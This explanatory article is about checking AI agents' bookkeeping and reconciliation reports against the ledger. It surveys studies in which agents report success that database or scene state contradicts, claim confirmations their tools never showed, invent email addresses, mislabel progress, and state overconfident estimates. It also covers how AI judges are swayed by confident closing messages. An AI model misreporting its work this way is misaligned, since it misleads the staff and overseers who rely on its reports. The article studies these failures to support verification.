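# Checking AI agents' financial reconciliation work against the ledger

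## What a reconciliation is and what an agent's report adds to it

In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money and explaining every difference between them. For example, a shop compares its cash account with its bank statement, and a company that takes card payments compares its sales with what the payment processor paid out. Bookkeepers usually do this at the end of each month, before they close the books (stop accepting entries for the month and treat its figures as final).

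AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop to carry out a task. When it finishes, it reports what it did, in prose or as a status field. That report is a claim about the books, so a person or a program has to check it against the ledger.

Ordinary companies are already giving this work to agents. The AI developer Anthropic announced ten agent templates in *Agents for financial services*, including a "general ledger reconciler" and a "month-end closer" that runs the closing checklist, prepares journal entries and produces reports on the close. Anthropic says users review and approve the work before anyone files it or acts on it. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Jake Shuster, finance chief of the healthcare company Garner Health, describes generating everything "from bank reconciliations to monthly close processes"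 through Anthropic's model Claude. His company has nearly 750 people, four of them in accounting. Pamarco, which makes components for printing machinery, has automated about 40% of its month-end tasks across seven legal entities, according to a Microsoft case study summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco’s Close*. Its agents look for outstanding tasks every hour, run the ones that are ready and email the results to staff. Because these accounts come from vendors and their customers, they are good evidence that companies use agents for this work but poor evidence that the entries are correct.

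### The books

Double-entry bookkeeping gives every transaction two equal sides, a debit and a credit. These terms mean only the left and right columns of an account. A debit increases an asset, such as cash, or an expense. A credit reduces an asset or increases a liability, the owners' equity or revenue. A journal entry is the dated record of one transaction, with the accounts, the amounts and a short description. The most important rule here is that total debits must equal total credits within an entry. *3.5 Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts*, a chapter of a free accounting textbook from OpenStax, gives this rule. An entry can have several debits and a single credit, which accountants call a compound entry.

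Posting copies each journal line to the account named on it. The general ledger is the full set of those accounts with their balances. An account with 5,000 of debits and 3,000 of credits has a debit balance of 2,000. Some accounts have a subledger that holds the detail. For example, the general ledger may have one figure for everything customers owe, while the subledger lists each customer and their invoices. The two should agree, and comparing them is also a reconciliation. Microsoft's *Lifetime Products rebalances workforce with autonomous agents in Dynamics 365* (2025) describes an agent that does this job at the consumer-goods maker Lifetime Products, matching and clearing transactions between the company's subledgers and its general ledger.

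The bank reconciliation is the most familiar kind. On any given day a company's cash account and its bank balance will probably differ, mostly because one side learned of a transaction before the other. SPSCC's *LO 8.6 Define the Purpose of a Bank Reconciliation*, a chapter from a college textbook, lists the usual causes. A deposit in transit is money that the company has booked but the bank has not yet recorded. An outstanding check is one that the company has written but the recipient has not yet cashed. The bank learns of its fees and interest before the company does. Differences with a known legitimate cause are called reconciling items, and the accountant uses them to bring both balances to the same corrected figure. For example, if the bank shows 12,000, with a deposit of 800 in transit and a check of 500 outstanding, the corrected bank balance is 12,300. If the books show 12,320 and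 nobody has entered a bank fee of 20, the corrected book balance is also 12,300. The deposit and the check only need time to clear, but the company has to record the fee with a journal entry. Errors by the company or the bank can also cause a difference, and whoever made the error has to correct it.

Reconciliation requires an organisation to decide which data source is authoritative for a given fact. That source is called the system of record. In The Daily Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, Alyona Mysko, a former finance chief who founded Fuelfinance, says that when two systems hold different revenue numbers and no rule settles which one to use, an AI system gets confused, as a person would. Her advice is to write the rules down and "decide where the final number lives". The bank's statement is the authority for the amount that reached the bank, the processor's file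 for the fees on a card sale, and the general ledger for what the company has recorded, though the ledger can be wrong about the money itself.

### One payout

A single card payout shows how these parts work together. A company made card sales of 10,000.00 in June. The processor collected the money, kept 290.00 in fees and paid the remaining 9,710.00 into the company's bank account on 30 June.

When the company booked the sales, it debited a clearing account. A clearing account holds amounts awaiting settlement and should return to zero when they settle. Stripe's *Select a report*, part of a large processor's documentation, describes customers who treat their balance at Stripe as "a temporary clearing account" and reconcile each payout against the batch of transactions behind it. So before the payout, the clearing account stands at 10,000.00. The entry that records the payout correctly is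 a compound one:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash | 9,710.00 | |
| Processing fees | 290.00 | |
| Clearing account | | 10,000.00 |

Real payouts can involve more deductions than the example. *How to Reconcile Payment Processor Payouts* (Thrift, 2026), a guide from a bookkeeping-software vendor, puts a usual fee at about 2.9% plus 30 cents per transaction, and the example leaves out the 30 cents. A processor may also deduct refunds, chargebacks (payments that the customer's bank has forcibly reversed) and a reserve, typically 5% to 15% of sales, that it holds for months. The most common mistake, according to the guide, is entering the net deposit as income, which hides the fees and understates sales. In the example, the sales are already on the books, so the same mistake would instead raise revenue to 19,710.00 and leave the clearing account at 10,000.00.

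### Four things that are easy to confuse

The company gives the payout to an agent, which works for a minute and reports "payout recorded and reconciled". There are now four things to tell apart.

The action requested is what the agent asked the accounting software to do, such as post an entry with specific accounts, amounts and a date. The tool response is what the software sent back, perhaps a success code and a journal number. The agent's report is the sentence that the finance team reads. The state of the ledger is what the cash, fees and clearing accounts now hold. When everything works, the four agree, so people get used to reading one and assuming the others match it.

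The agent's request, the software's response, the ledger and the agent's report can all disagree. The request may name the wrong account, and the software will accept it because the entry balances. Many accounting systems also let a user create a draft entry that changes no balance until somebody approves it, so the software can return a journal number while the ledger stays the same. Companies often want this approval step. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the accounting-software firm Aptitude, told The Daily Upside that preparing a journal for a person to approve and acting autonomously carry different risks and need different controls. An agent that prepares a draft and reports it as "recorded" blurs that distinction. Delayed updates and repeated requests can also make the response differ from the ledger.

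The gap between the tool's response and the agent's report is specific to agents. *Silent Success*, an engineering essay on tianpan.co, describes one such failure. The agent attempts an update, and the model receives an error saying the service is unavailable. The model then ends its turn by saying, in effect, that it has queued the update and the change will appear shortly. The essay recommends logging the agent's claim and the tool response separately, raising an alert when they differ, and treating the response as the authoritative record. This would catch the unreported error but not the unapproved draft, where the response and report agree but the ledger hasn't changed. Financial work therefore also has to be checked against the ledger.

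Researchers who evaluate agents make the same distinction. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the system it was working on. Its example is an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a false claim that ended up in a user's calendar. An agent booking flights described a confirmation page without taking the page snapshot that would have supported the description. It then created two real calendar events, with a reservation number and "confirmed" status, and told the user that the booking was done. The paper concludes that people should judge a run by the state the tools observed and by what the agent produced downstream, as well as by its narration.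 In a finance department, the equivalent of the calendar event would be a ticked line on the closing checklist, which the next person would rely on.

### Five ledgers behind one sentence

The report "Payout recorded and reconciled" is compatible with at least five states of the ledger. The table gives the balances at 30 June, assuming no other entries were posted to these accounts during the month.

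| What happened | Cash | Processing fees | Clearing account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing posted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10,000.00 debit |
| Posted twice | 19,420.00 | 580.00 | 10,000.00 credit |
| Posted to the wrong account (fee charged to office supplies) | 9,710.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Posted in the wrong period (dated 1 July) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10,000.00 debit |
| Posted correctly | 9,710.00 | 290.00 | 0.00 |

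Debits equal credits in every row, so all five pass the most basic test of a set of books. Thrift calls a zero balance in the clearing account "the proof", and checking for it does expose the missing entry, the double entry and the July entry. It misses the misplaced fee, which leaves the clearing account at zero. Cash still agrees with the bank and total profit is right, so only someone who opens the fees account will find 290.00 missing. The June balances also cannot distinguish an entry that nobody posted from one posted in July, so the checker has to look at July to tell which happened.

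Posting to the wrong account is a common human error too. *How to use Copilot to detect balance sheet errors* (2026), from the English accountancy body ICAEW, describes how Joe Burns, who runs an IT company, found negative figures in odd places on his balance sheet. The company had entered "income in advance" (money received before it did the work, a liability) as "accrued income" (money earned but not yet billed, an asset). Burns built an agent in Microsoft's Copilot that traced the fault and produced a file of correcting entries. The next day he asked his external accountants to check its work, and they confirmed both the diagnosis and the fix. This was only one case, and Burns could rely on the agent's work because the accountants had checked it.

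An entry can land in the wrong period because of which date was used. Stripe offers one report that selects transactions by the day they changed the balance and another that selects them by the day the payout became available. In Stripe's example, the first report shows $150 of activity over three days, while the second shows $60 of payouts for the same days, partly from earlier sales. Both reports are correct, but an agent that takes the date from one and the amount from the other can produce an entry that balances but belongs to a different month.

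### The report as a hypothesis

Treating the agent's report as a hypothesis means working out what the ledger must show if the report is true, then checking whether it does. If the report on the June payout is true, the general ledger must hold exactly one entry for that payout, dated in June, that debits cash 9,710.00, debits processing fees 290.00 and credits the clearing account 10,000.00. Nothing from this batch should remain in the clearing account, and the bank statement should show one matching deposit of 9,710.00. If any of these checks fails, that is enough to reject the report as it stands.

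A checker who treats the agent's report as a prediction can still use it to decide which entry to look for, but not as evidence that the entry is there. The checker also doesn't need to know why the agent was wrong, because a suppressed error, a draft awaiting approval and a badly chosen account all make the ledger differ from the prediction.

Ledgers are unusually well suited to this kind of test because they follow so many fixed rules. Gould, in *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problems?*, lists several: opening balances plus movements equal closing balances, journals are complete and balanced, and totals equal the sum of their parts. He calls checking these "calculator work" and argues against giving it to a language model, since 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 records still leaves ten wrong. Gould works for Circit, an audit technology company, so he has a stake in the argument, but the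 arithmetic holds regardless. The same arithmetic applies to a language model used as the checker, whereas a short program can compare a ledger balance with 10,000.00 and give the same answer every time.

"Reconciled" is harder to test than "recorded" because it may mean three things of very different strength: that the agent paired a bank line with an entry, that two closing balances agree, or that somebody has explained every difference. The textbook page *Bank Reconciliation* describes an employee who takes 5,000 dollars from the company's account early in the month and pays it back near the end. Neither movement appears in the books, but the closing balances agree, so an ordinary reconciliation finds nothing. A proof of cash would reveal the discrepancy because the accountant also compares the month's total receipts and total payments on the bank statement with those in the books. An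 agent that reports "reconciled" after comparing only closing balances would be accurate in a narrow sense but would miss both movements.

Checking an agent's reconciliation against the ledger combines an old accounting control with a habit of software engineers. *Bank Reconciliation* recommends that the person who reconciles the bank account have no other part in receiving or paying out cash, so that a fraud would need two people. Software engineers face a different risk: a program that writes to a database over a network can fail halfway, so careful engineers query the database afterwards to see what it holds. tianpan.co bases its advice to "demote the agent's claim to a hypothesis" on this risk. An agent that posts entries raises both concerns. It prepares the entry and also describes it, which separation of duties is meant to prevent, and it relies on software calls that can fail without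 anyone noticing.

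## How often agents report success that the records contradict

The clearest measurements of false success come from simulated companies and apps, because researchers know what the database should hold after each run and can read all of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado, uses two collections of such runs. The larger one comes from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent works in customer service for an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. A second AI model plays a customer who asks for something such as a refund or a different flight. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to change the company's records. The benchmark's code then compares the final state of the simulated systems with the state the task required, and the run passes if they match, whatever the agent told the customer.

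### Failures in customer service

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight families of AI models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The final database state was right in 8,146 runs and wrong in 1,730. Advani then sorted the closing messages of the failed runs using two text patterns, one for claims of success such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and one for admissions of failure such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A message that matched only the claim pattern counted as a false success, one that matched only the admission pattern counted as an honest failure, and any other message counted as ambiguous. A human check of 200 failures agreed with the pattern-based labels in 91.5% of cases.

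| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the failures. Agents failed in about 22% of the airline runs and claimed success in 45% of those failures, so roughly one airline run in ten ended in a false success. The rate for retail was about the same. Across all three domains, 616 of 9,876 runs, or 6%, ended in a false success.

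Models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. Anthropic's two models were at 30 to 35%, and Google's Gemini models and GLM-5 at 40 to 50%. The Qwen model reasons at length before answering, but Advani found that in these runs it wrote down reasons to think the action had worked and never queried the system to check. That is one model on one benchmark, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. A finance team comparing models would also need to know how often each one fails, because a model that correctly reports most of its failures may still fail often.

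The telecom figure may be lower because the customer can check the agent's work. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act, for example by testing the connection, and so can contradict a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani considers this consistent with the idea that independent verification suppresses false success, but doesn't claim that it is the cause. The benchmark has only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes in all, and troubleshooting a phone differs from changing a booking in many ways besides who can see the result. Settling the question would require running the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

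### A status field instead of a sentence

The study used text patterns to identify claims by customer-service agents, so those results could reflect how politely the agents write. The smaller collection, from AppWorld, avoids this problem because both the claim and the outcome are stored as data, and nobody has to interpret a sentence. AppWorld simulates personal apps for email, calendars, payments, music and shopping. Its agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and tests then check the apps' databases. The closest equivalent in accounting is an agent that ticks an item on the closing checklist.

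Of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani counted, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". That percentage depends heavily on which runs Advani kept. The public AppWorld data has 8,190 runs from four agent designs, meaning four ways of connecting a model to its tools. Two of the designs always wrote "success" when they finished and never wrote "fail". Advani left them out because their status couldn't be used to tell how the agent assessed its own work. Advani also left out the 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing any status.

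These exclusions have opposite effects on the share of failures with a false claim. Including the designs that always write "success" would raise it, because every failure they finished would count as false. Including the silent runs would lower it. The two designs in the final set had 1,042 silent runs, and if all of those were failures, the share would fall from 75.8% to about 49%. Both figures are reasonable, but the higher one covers only failed runs that reported a status, while the lower one covers all failed runs.

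The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024. Their shares ran from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. Both the models and the tasks differ from those behind the airline and retail figures, so comparing the figures is not evidence that AppWorld's agents are less honest. The AppWorld results do establish that false success also occurs when the claim is a database entry.

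In AppWorld, false success made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. In a typical false success, the agent fetched the list of payment transactions several times, changed nothing and wrote "success". False success made up the smallest share of failures, 65.2%, on shopping tasks, which require the agent to place an order or make a payment. If bookkeeping agents behave similarly, simple entries would deserve more attention from reviewers than they usually get.

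### AI judges that read the transcript

Many companies that monitor agents use an AI judge, a language model that reads the transcript of a run and decides whether the agent did the job. This is attractive because the judge needs no access to the underlying system.

Advani used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well judges separate false successes from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.0.

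Across five judge models with five prompts each, the highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt told the judge to go through a checklist, and another told it to go through the run turn by turn. Some judges also received the full task specification, including the list of expected actions, which the agent never had. Sonnet scored 0.632 with it, so lack of information about the task was not the main problem.

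Confident wording seems to explain much of the judges' error. Sonnet scored 0.576 with the agent's closing message in the transcript and reached its best score when Advani removed that message. A comparison between false successes and honest failures also supports this explanation. Both kinds of run failed, so a judge that recognised this would rate them about equally and score near 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually rated the agent that admitted failure as the worse one. In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of honest failures in a confident tone and left the rest of the run unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

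The study also gives a best judge score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every run in that comparison had failed. A judge that correctly called all of them failures would also have scored about 0.5.

Judges did better in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint exercise by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes. In one run, an agent emailed a new employee that the staff handbook was attached. The judge checked the tool call that sent the email, found no attachment and marked the criterion as unmet. The institutes report that the judge generally caught such cases, but they give no rate, and their staff routinely reviewed only a tenth of the runs. This judge had an easier job because each task came with 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no criteria, written as facts where possible. A judge may well be able to tell whether an email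 had an attachment even if it is poor at telling whether the agent succeeded. But it can still check only what went through the agent's tools, so it could miss that the accounting software holds an entry as a draft.

Advani also trained a much simpler program that counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them go with false success. "Successfully" and "has been" were among the strongest signals. On tasks that were not in its training data, the program reached an AUROC of 0.83. If a team reviewed the 10% of runs that the program rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs it reviewed would be false alarms. In a batch of 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the team would review 100 runs, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20.

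At the same 10% flag rate, the best judge found only 13% of false successes, but the two results aren't directly comparable. False successes made up about 7% of the runs the program sorted and about 45% of those the judge sorted, as calculated from the published figures. Flagging 10% of the judge's runs could therefore catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag were correct. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, and the program's is still clearly higher, at 0.83 versus 0.64.

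The bigger problem for a finance team is that the program learns the vocabulary of one kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the score dropped to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much above the best judge. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one version's score to around 0.8. A company would therefore need someone to label examples from its own books by comparing runs with the ledger. Advani recommends using the program only to decide which runs to review first, and checking the recorded state directly where the stakes are high.

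### Progress reports err in both directions

An agent working through a month-end close also reports its progress along the way, and other software may start or stop work based on those reports. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether such reports are accurate. They used the tasks from tau2-bench but told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: it needs information, it is ready to act, it has changed something but isn't finished, or the task is complete. Before looking at the agent's tag, they determined the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated system and reading its state.

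Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks rarely gave a tag. Most of the rest were accurate at some stages and poor at others. The table shows the share of correct tags for four of them.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

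GPT-6 Astra at first scored zero at every stage because it put its tags inside a structured data format that the scoring program did not accept. Wang and colleagues removed this wrapper and counted again, and the figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from that second count. Anyone who builds an automatic check on agents' status fields could likewise conclude that a model is always wrong when only its formatting differs.

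Some of the errors are premature claims of completion. In one run, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The agent measured 27.5 Mbps and declared the task done, and the software stopped. Among the five models that were weakest mid-task, such claims made up 10 to 18% of the wrong tags at that stage. The other 82 to 90% named a stage that the task had already left. For instance, an agent that had already changed a record still reported that it was getting ready to act.

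In a separate set of scripted scenarios, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for an unfinished step and told the agent that another system was responsible for that step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, though the step was still undone. Wang and colleagues made both changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Accounting has many similar handovers, such as a payment that the bank's system must release. In these cases, "complete" may mean only that the agent has nothing left to do.

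The newest models tended to make the opposite error, reporting finished work as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra was right at all 726 mid-task checkpoints but at only 48.1% of the 135 after completion. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a milder form of the same pattern. When any of the three gave a wrong tag after completion, it was always for an earlier stage. This may partly reflect disagreement about what "complete" means. Some tasks end correctly when the agent hands the customer to a human, and an agent could reasonably consider that problem unresolved. The models also rarely used the "complete" tag before the customer had confirmed that the problem was gone. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that caution causes the errors.

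When an agent reports finished work as unfinished, the work may be done twice. Suppose the agent posts the June payout correctly but reports that the job is still in progress. A supervisor may reassign it, or an hourly search for outstanding tasks, like the one Pamarco runs, could pick it up if it relied on the agent's status. Unless the accounting software catches the duplicate, the books will then show the payout twice. If the task had been to pay a supplier, the company would have paid twice. A finance team that checks only claims of success against the ledger will miss these cases. It also has to look up the entry before anyone repeats work that an agent has reported as failed or unfinished.

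### Claims without a fresh look

The database studies don't establish whether agents could see evidence of their failures. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) could answer that, although its agents control robot arms and do no accounting. It tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated tasks, such as standing up a row of dominoes or building a house from blocks. The agent decides when it has finished, and a separate program uses the recorded positions of the objects to determine whether the task succeeded. The agent never sees the result.

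Claude claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%. Of all their completion claims, 26.0% of Claude's and 21.8% of Astra's were false. Newer models therefore have this problem too.

For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues then gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the task instructions and the last camera images the agent had received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of Astra's, and confirmed more than 95% of the true completions, so the evidence was usually in the images. In one case, Astra mentioned in its closing statement that a chess knight was lying on its side, but still reported the goal as reached. The system sent the agents new images after every movement, but they made most of their false claims (69.7% of Claude's and 92.1% of Astra's) without looking at the scene again first.

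This judge did much better than Advani's, and one plausible reason is that it saw a photograph of the table's final state rather than the agent's account of it. The comparison is loose because the judge was a newer model and Bai and colleagues had removed six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image. Still, querying the ledger is more like looking at the photograph than reading the transcript.

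Bai and colleagues also tried having a program report to the agent whether each grasp and placement had worked. The share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and the success rate stayed at 73.3%. An agent can carry out each movement properly and still build the wrong thing, just as it can receive a success code for every journal entry when the clearing account doesn't return to zero.

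In September 2026, a developer working alone published a much smaller experiment with web browsers. Two models (Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b) each attempted four small tasks 20 times under normal conditions. After each run, a program checked the web page against a condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. The agent failed but reported success in 91 of the 160 runs, and it never reported a failure. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time, and both failed almost every time at a counting task, though Mistral Small did slightly better. On a deletion task, Mistral Small failed but reported success in 12 runs, compared with two for gpt-oss-120b.

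Nobody else has repeated this work, and 20 runs are enough to tell a task that always fails from one that never does, but little more. In one exception, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs when the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through. The return of the login page was hard to miss. An expired session or an error page in accounting software would be just as easy to notice, but a fee in the wrong expense account produces no error.

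In an earlier test by the same developer, another model, Llama-3.3-70B, undid its own login in 34 of 89 runs. It logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof that the login had worked, and then clicked the link. Its final report cited the return of the "Login" link as evidence of success. The developer can't extend the test because the company that hosted the model has withdrawn it.

### Five causes

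These studies used simulated shops, apps and robots and a few web pages, not a company's live ledger. Even the accounting benchmarks, which come closer to the work, use prepared cases. Multiplying a month's entries by 45% or 10% therefore would not give a reliable count of false reports. The kinds of mistakes the agents made carry over more easily, because a bookkeeping agent also reads records, sends requests and interprets replies. The table sorts these mistakes by cause and applies each to the June payout.

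| Cause | What happened in a test | What the June ledger could show |
|---|---|---|
| No write | An agent read payment transactions, changed nothing and wrote "success" | No entry; clearing account 10,000.00 debit |
| Wrong write | An agent guessed a new employee's email address and sent the message there | An entry with the fee in office supplies; clearing account 0.00 |
| Partial write | An agent sent the welcome email without the handbook | Cash recorded but not the fee; clearing account 290.00 debit |
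| Misread response | An agent pressed "Pay" and reported a confirmation that its tools had never shown | A draft awaiting approval; clearing account 10,000.00 debit |
| Correct work later undone | An agent logged in and then logged itself out | An entry and its reversal; clearing account 10,000.00 debit |

The email examples come from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Several agents made up an address that resembled the company's instead of looking up the real one in the database. Such an address doesn't trigger a software error, and neither does a balanced entry in the wrong account. The partial write in the table assumes that the agent records the payout as two entries, one for the cash and one for the fee, and that only the cash entry goes through.

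The causes can overlap, and none of the studies counts how often each one occurs. In Advani's study, for example, 616 runs ended in the wrong state although the agent claimed success, but the label doesn't distinguish a refund the agent never issued from one for the wrong amount.

The right repair depends on why the report was false. Three rows of the table leave the clearing account at 10,000.00 debit, so the balance alone shows that the report is false but not why. If the agent wrote nothing, posting the entry is the right repair. If a draft is waiting, posting a new entry brings the clearing account to zero, and the books look correct until a manager approves the draft and the payout is recorded twice. If the agent reversed the entry, someone first has to find out why, or the agent may do it again.

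## Why a model's confidence is not evidence that an entry is correct

To save effort, a finance team may ask the agent to report its confidence in each entry and check only the doubtful ones against the ledger. But a report of 99% confidence in the June payout could refer either to whether the entry has the right accounts and amounts or to whether the general ledger now contains it.

A model can learn accounting rules in training, such as that a processor's fee is an expense, but whether the ledger holds an entry depends on what one company's software just did. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper's result implies that a model fresh from its initial training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The posting of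 the June payout is an even harder case because it happened after training ended, so the agent can learn of it only from the software's response or by querying the ledger. A model could therefore choose the right accounts 99 times in 100, report that rate accurately, and still not know that the software saved its entry as a draft.

### What a claim of success is worth

A claim of success is evidence only to the extent that the agent makes it more often after succeeding than after failing. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

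likelihood ratio = P(claim given success) / P(claim given failure)

Multiplying the odds of success before the claim by this ratio gives the odds after it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports 1,404 successful airline runs and 393 failed ones, and agents claimed success in 45% of the failures, or about 177. The study doesn't count claims among the successful runs, so this calculation assumes that agents claimed success in all of them. The ratio is then 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2. The odds of success rise from 3.6 to 1 before the claim to 7.9 to 1 after it, and the chance of success rises from 78% to about 89%. Counting runs gives the same answer, since 1,404 of the 1,581 claims would be true and about one in nine would be false.

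The result doesn't depend much on the assumption. If the agents claimed only 90% of their successes, the ratio would be 2.0 and the chance of success 88%. If the failed runs with ambiguous closing messages also counted as claims, the ratio would be 1.6 and the chance 85%.

It depends much more on the agent. In the table, the airline starting point stays at 78%, and only the share of failures that the agent reports as successes changes. The shares for the two named models come from all three customer-service domains, so the last column is a rough guide.

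| Agent | Failures claimed as successes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success after a claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 7.7 | 96% |
| All airline runs | 45% | 2.2 | 89% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview | 79% | 1.3 | 82% |
| An agent that always claims success | 100% | 1.0 | 78% |

The last row describes the two AppWorld designs that wrote "success" every time they finished. Their claims are no evidence that a task succeeded, because the agent would have written the same word if it had failed. The Qwen model's claims are nearly as uninformative, even though its reasoning before a false success averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. A long explanation is therefore not evidence that the agent checked anything.

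An agent's admission of failure is stronger evidence than its claim of success. The admission would be conclusive if agents claimed every success, because any run without a claim would then be a failure. In practice it is weaker than that, since GPT-6 Astra marked finished telecom work as unfinished about half the time.

A ledger query can have a much higher ratio. Suppose a query always finds a correct entry when one exists, but also falsely finds one in 1% of cases where none exists. The ratio is then 100, and a positive result raises the chance of success from 78% to 99.7%.

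### Calibration and discrimination

A stated probability could carry more information than a plain claim of success if the agent gives lower numbers to the entries it gets wrong. Its usefulness depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of entries that are correct. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the entries it marks "80%" are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right entries higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is again AUROC, and a score of 0.5 still means the confidence separates right from wrong entries no better than guessing.

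To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the standard formula:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose an agent marks 600 entries as 95% certain and gets 540 of them right (90%). It marks another 400 as 70% certain and gets 320 right (80%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points for 60% of the entries and 10 points for the other 40%, so the calibration error is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. The agent is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and taking absolute values keeps the two gaps from offsetting each other.

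Even with perfectly calibrated confidence scores, a finance team would not know which entries to correct. If an agent posts 10,000 entries with 99% confidence in each and gets 9,900 right, its calibration error is zero. But the team can't use the scores to find the 100 wrong entries, because every entry has the same score.

A combined measure can hide this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct entry counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, and use the result as their overall measure of an agent's predictability. The agent with 100 unidentified errors would score 0.99. When errors are rare, a vendor could truthfully advertise such a score for a system that can't find any of them.

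### How confident agents are in their own work

Early studies of model confidence used question answering. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could predict which questions they would get right, and Xiong and colleagues (2023) studied the confidence that models state after answering. An agent has to make a harder estimate because its success depends on a long series of actions.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to repair or extend an existing program. For each task, a fresh agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one condition, it saw only the task and the existing code. In another, it reviewed the finished change, and in a third, it reviewed the change after being told to look for bugs. None of the estimating agents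 could run the tests that decided the outcome.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after review | Estimate after bug-finding review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the estimates were far too high. Those made after the ordinary review were also poor at separating successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. The estimates made before the attempt did slightly better (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer estimated 82% after seeing a plausible change, which then failed. Kaddour and colleagues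 suggest that a finished solution draws attention to how reasonable it looks and away from how hard the task was. A balanced journal entry with a sensible description could have the same effect on a reviewer.

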